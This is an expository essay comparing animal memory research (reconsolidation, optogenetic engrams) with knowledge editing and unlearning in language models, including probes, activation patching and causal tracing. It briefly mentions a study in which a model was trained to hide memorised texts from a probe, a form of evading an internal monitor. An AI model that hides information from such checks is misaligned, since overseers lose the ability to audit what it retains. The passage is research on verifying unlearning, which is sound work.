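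Chalkia and colleagues argue that it is premature to look for special conditions before the original effect has been replicated exactly. Their argument is persuasive for their own experiment, which closely matched the original, but it matters less for other procedures. Some newer work is positive. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* reports short-term loss of fear after a reminder and extinction, but attributes short-term and long-term losses to different mechanisms. But *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (*Scientific Reports*, 2022) reports that a laboratory studying these conditions failed to replicate its own earlier work.

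Even the research on drugs may look more consistent than it is. Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2020), in *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, found evidence of publication bias, meaning that positive results were more likely to be published. The evidence for reconsolidation in animals is still much stronger than the evidence that people can overwrite a memory by learning something new just after recalling it.

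### Recall that changes nothing

Reconsolidation has no direct counterpart in an ordinary language model, because recalling a fact doesn't change the model's weights or make the fact easier to edit. If engineers ask one copy of a model about the Danube a thousand times and leave another copy unused, the two copies still have identical weights, and the same edit will change both in the same way. Nader's rats, by contrast, responded differently to the drug depending on whether they had just heard the tone.

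Training includes something like recall, because the model makes a prediction before gradient descent adjusts its weights. A fact that the training text calls up is therefore more exposed to change than an unrelated one. But if the engineers stop after the prediction, the weights don't change, and there is no unstable period when the model has to store the fact again.

Engineers therefore have no reason to prompt a model with an old fact just before editing it. A product that trains on its own conversations would change with use, but the training would change the weights, not the recall.

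### Switching memories on with light

The distinction between storage and access carries over to models better than reconsolidation does. Some of the best evidence for this distinction in animals comes from optogenetics, a way of controlling neurons with light. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes how researchers tag the cells that are active while a mouse learns something. The tagged cells produce a light-sensitive protein, so shining light on them later makes them fire again.

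*Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* describes how Steve Ramirez and colleagues used this technique in 2013 to make mice fear a harmless place. While a mouse explored box A, the researchers tagged active cells in its dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. They then put the mouse in box B and shocked it while using light to reactivate the tagged cells. Afterwards, the mouse feared box A, although it had never received a shock there.

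Researchers call this a false memory, but the mouse's fear of the box doesn't show that it seemed to remember a shock there, as a person with a false memory would. The experiment does show that activity in a small set of cells can stand in for a place when the brain forms a new association. ROME works somewhat similarly, attaching a new value to the unchanged key for "the Danube", although it calculates the change instead of leaving the model to learn it as the mouse's brain did.

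According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, the procedure worked with cells in the dentate gyrus but not with cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. This may not mean that CA1 lacks the memory, because *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* mentions earlier evidence that the usual rate of light pulses, 20 per second, is ineffective at bringing back memories through CA1. An intervention can therefore fail because of how the researchers stimulated the cells rather than what the cells store.

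Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, used light to recover a memory instead of creating one. According to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, they gave mice shocks in a box, tagged the active cells and injected anisomycin straight afterwards. The drug prevented the usual strengthening of connections between neurons, and the mice later behaved as if they had forgotten the shocks. But when the researchers shone light on the tagged cells, the fear came back.

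The researchers also found that connections between tagged cells in the hippocampus and those in the amygdala were still enhanced in the mice with amnesia. Susumu Tonegawa, who led the laboratory, told Healthcare in Europe (2015), in *Retrograde amnesia*, that such memories might be "inaccessible for recall" rather than erased.

The result is strong evidence that amnesia can leave something in storage, but weaker evidence that the whole memory survived, because the researchers supplied part of it. Their tags recorded which cells had been active and the light reproduced that activity, so the brain had to retain only a pathway from those cells to fear.

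In a study of infant memories, researchers tagged cells in 17-day-old mice while the mice received shocks in a box. They tested the mice at 63 days, by which age mice have normally forgotten such an early experience. The mice froze more when light stimulated the tagged cells. Light had no such effect on control mice, which had spent the same time in the box without shocks, so stimulating just any group of tagged cells is not enough to cause freezing.

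These results also make Nader's experiment harder to interpret. If a rat no longer freezes at a tone, the drug may have destroyed the fear memory or only stopped the tone from triggering it. Hardwicke and colleagues point out that memories lost in this way have returned in several other animal studies, which would be hard to explain if the drug had destroyed them.

### Where an edited model's old answer comes from

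An edited model can also keep an old answer that ordinary questions don't bring out. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary question but the old one to a carefully crafted prompt. This resembles the surface compliance that Gu and colleagues found using multiple-choice questions, but Xie's team looked for its cause inside the model.

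A transformer carries information forward in the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The total at the last word of the prompt determines what the model writes next. When a superficial edit fails, the stream first favours the new answer, then switches to the old one as it passes through the layers. Xie and colleagues trace the switch largely to attention components in the later layers, which bring information about the old answer to the last word.

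They then took these components apart with singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the pattern v is in the input and adds a proportional amount of the pattern u to the output, scaled by σ. Xie and colleagues found that particular output patterns encoded the original answer and contributed to its return. In a model edited to place the Danube's mouth in the Adriatic, one such pattern might still make the model more likely to answer "Black Sea".

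This helps explain how an edit can work and still leave the old answer available. ROME and MEMIT change feed-forward weights, so anything stored in the later attention weights stays the same. However, the crafted prompts need a control, because a model that never knew where the Danube ends might still answer "the Black Sea" if the prompt hints at it.

When an edit disappears, the old answer doesn't always come back. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes an edit that changed a model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". After further training, the model answered "London". Some edits that had failed at first also began to work after further training, possibly because another edit had been suppressing them. The researchers picked out these cases by hand, so we can't tell from them how common either outcome is, but they show that a new answer, like an old one, can be present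 in a model without appearing in its output.

### A secret that a model no longer gives away

Researchers can use a probe to look for a trace that no prompt brings out. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a tiny transformer with 810,496 weights to complete a sentence with a secret, such as the number 88492. They tried five published unlearning methods, four of which stopped the model from giving the secret. After each of the five, a probe could still tell the memorised text from a control with 100 per cent accuracy. In a related test, they edited the model's attention weights to suppress the secret, and a single step of training on the secret brought it back.

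Neither result is as strong as it sounds. A model with only one secret gives the probe only one memorised text to learn from, so the probe can succeed just by recognising the words. Rupa and Andy acknowledge this problem. They also tried a decoy that ended "Orion is 12345" instead of "Orion is 88492", and took the probe's perfect score to mean that it wasn't using the numbers. But the model processes text from left to right, so its internal activity is identical for both texts until the numbers begin, and the probe could only have told them apart by using the numbers.

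The single training step is also hard to interpret. Rupa and Andy list two steps for the unedited model, which already gave the secret and should have needed none. They give no figure for a model that had never learned the secret, so nobody can calculate savings. When they trained the edited model on ordinary text that left out the secret, its probability of giving the secret stayed below 0.3 per cent for all 50 steps. In the larger unlearned models, by contrast, training on unrelated text brought removed knowledge back.

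A second version of the experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained the probe on eight of nine secrets and their controls, then tested it on the ninth, so the probe could not rely on having seen that secret's words.

| Model | Lowest probability of giving a secret | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised the secrets | 98% | 100% |
| Then edited with MEMIT | 0.008% | 100% |
| Then trained to imitate a model without the secrets | 0.003% | 92.2% |
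| Never memorised them | 0.0007% | 66.1% |

The table gives the lowest probability for each model, so some secrets may have remained easier to extract. Even so, two models that behave almost identically can give quite different probe results. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from relearning speed when they trained a bilingual model to imitate one that had never learned Korean. A better control here would start from the same random weights as the memorised model, because some of the difference may come from the starting weights.

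The probe can detect that a model has memorised a passage but can't show what the passage contains. Someone using it could learn that a sentence about Orion was probably in the training data but couldn't get the number from the probe. Jacoby's participants were in a similar position when Sebastian Weisdorf's name seemed familiar but they couldn't remember why.

Rupa and Andy found signs of memorisation in ordinary pretrained models too, with up to about seven billion weights. The memorised texts included standard software licences, and the controls were paraphrases of them. However, a version of the smallest model with random weights produced more than half of the average effect, mostly in the early layers. A probe trained on texts that this model had memorised in its original training did no better than chance on a secret the researchers added later. Results from planted secrets may therefore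 not apply to facts that a model learned in its original training, such as where the Danube ends.

### Readable information that the model may not use

A probe can use any pattern in a model's activity that helps it, including one that the model's later layers ignore. Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, and the next layer computes the answer from the first number alone. If the second number indicates whether the model has memorised the passage, a probe can read it perfectly, but changing that number will not affect the answer.

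To test whether a model uses a pattern, researchers can remove it and see what happens. If h is the activity and w is a direction of length one that the probe reads, the activity without that direction is

h′ = h − (h·w)w

In the example, w is (0, 1), so h′ is (2, 0) and the answer stays the same.

Rupa and Andy did this in the fourth layer of a model with 70 million weights. The probe's advantage over its control at that layer fell from 64 to 16 percentage points, but the model still reproduced the memorised texts. The average probability of each correct word fragment fell by no more than about 11 per cent. Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction the probe reads is separable from the mechanism that produces the text.

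That conclusion is probably right, but later layers partly rebuilt the pattern after its removal. The model could have used the rebuilt version, so the test doesn't completely rule out that recall depends on the pattern. In another experiment, the researchers found the three attention components, out of 32, that contributed most to producing the nine secrets in the tiny model, and trained the model with a constraint on those three alone. This almost eliminated recall, yet the probe still scored between 83 and 89 per cent, so most of what it detected evidently came from elsewhere.

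The same caution applies to the truth probes of Slocum and colleagues. If a probe classifies an implanted claim as true, something in the model's activity distinguishes the claim from a falsehood, but that difference may not affect the model's answers.

A low probe score can be misleading too. Rupa and Andy trained one model to hide memorised texts from a probe, and a new probe then got every classification wrong. Reversing the new probe's answers would make them all correct, so its score of zero does not show that the information was erased. In a yes-or-no test, a score of 50 per cent, the same as guessing, suggests that nothing is left.

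### Telling suppression from lasting change

A probe can't show by itself whether removed knowledge will return, so Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) combined internal measurements with retraining in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They applied six unlearning methods to two language models and three kinds of data, then sorted the results by whether a little retraining restored the original behaviour and whether unlearning had ruined the model's other abilities. Engineers want irreversible forgetting that doesn't ruin other abilities, but the team found this exceptionally difficult to achieve.

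Their measurements compare the unlearned model's activity with the original's. One measures how far the directions in which activity varies most have turned. Another, centred kernel alignment, measures whether texts that produce similar activity in one model also do so in the other. The team also used Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity that Ataee and Triantafillou later applied to the same problem. If a model has stopped giving an answer but its activity has hardly changed, the answer is probably only suppressed.

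A large change is harder to interpret because general damage to the model can also cause one. Xu and colleagues found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, but they could only show that the retraining they tried didn't reverse it.

Activation patching is a more direct test. Researchers copy activity from the original model into the unlearned one and check whether the answer returns. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses this technique to judge how deep unlearning goes. The technique resembles shining light on Ryan's tagged cells and raises the same doubt, since the copied activity may itself contain the answer. A good control would copy the same activity into a matching model that never learned the fact. If that model also answers "Black Sea", the answer came from the copied activity and not from anything left in the unlearned model's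 weights.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

To choose which layers to change, engineers using locate-then-edit methods often rely on causal tracing. They disrupt the model's processing of a name such as "the Danube", restore one piece of its normal activity and measure how much of the right answer comes back. Rupa and Andy express the result as

effect = (P_restored − P_disrupted) / (P_normal − P_disrupted)

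where each P is the probability of the right answer. If the probability is 0.9 normally, 0.1 after the disruption and 0.5 after restoring one component, the effect of that component is 0.5.

In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared these tracing results with how well edits worked in different layers and found almost no relationship (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*). Edits often succeeded in layers that tracing had not picked out, and sometimes worked better there.

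Tracing finds places where restoring information is enough to recover the answer. An edit only has to override that information somewhere before the model writes its reply, so it can work at a different place. As Hase and colleagues point out, a successful edit at a traced location does not show that the location was necessary or the best one to edit.

Rupa and Andy's work includes a small test of the same question, although they don't present it that way. They trained eight tiny models, each with a different secret, then edited the attention components that tracing had identified. The edit succeeded in four models and failed in the other four. The edit with the strongest tracing effect, 0.88, failed, while one with an effect of 0.66 succeeded. Every successful edit changed at least nine components, while no failed edit changed more than five. Rupa and Andy also varied the length of training,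 so they can't say that the number of components caused the difference.

More recent methods still target particular locations in the model. For unlearning, *TULIP* (2026) picks the layers for each input rather than fixing them in advance. This may suit facts that a model handles in different places, but Hase and colleagues' objection still applies. Answering it requires making the same change in other layers and comparing the results.
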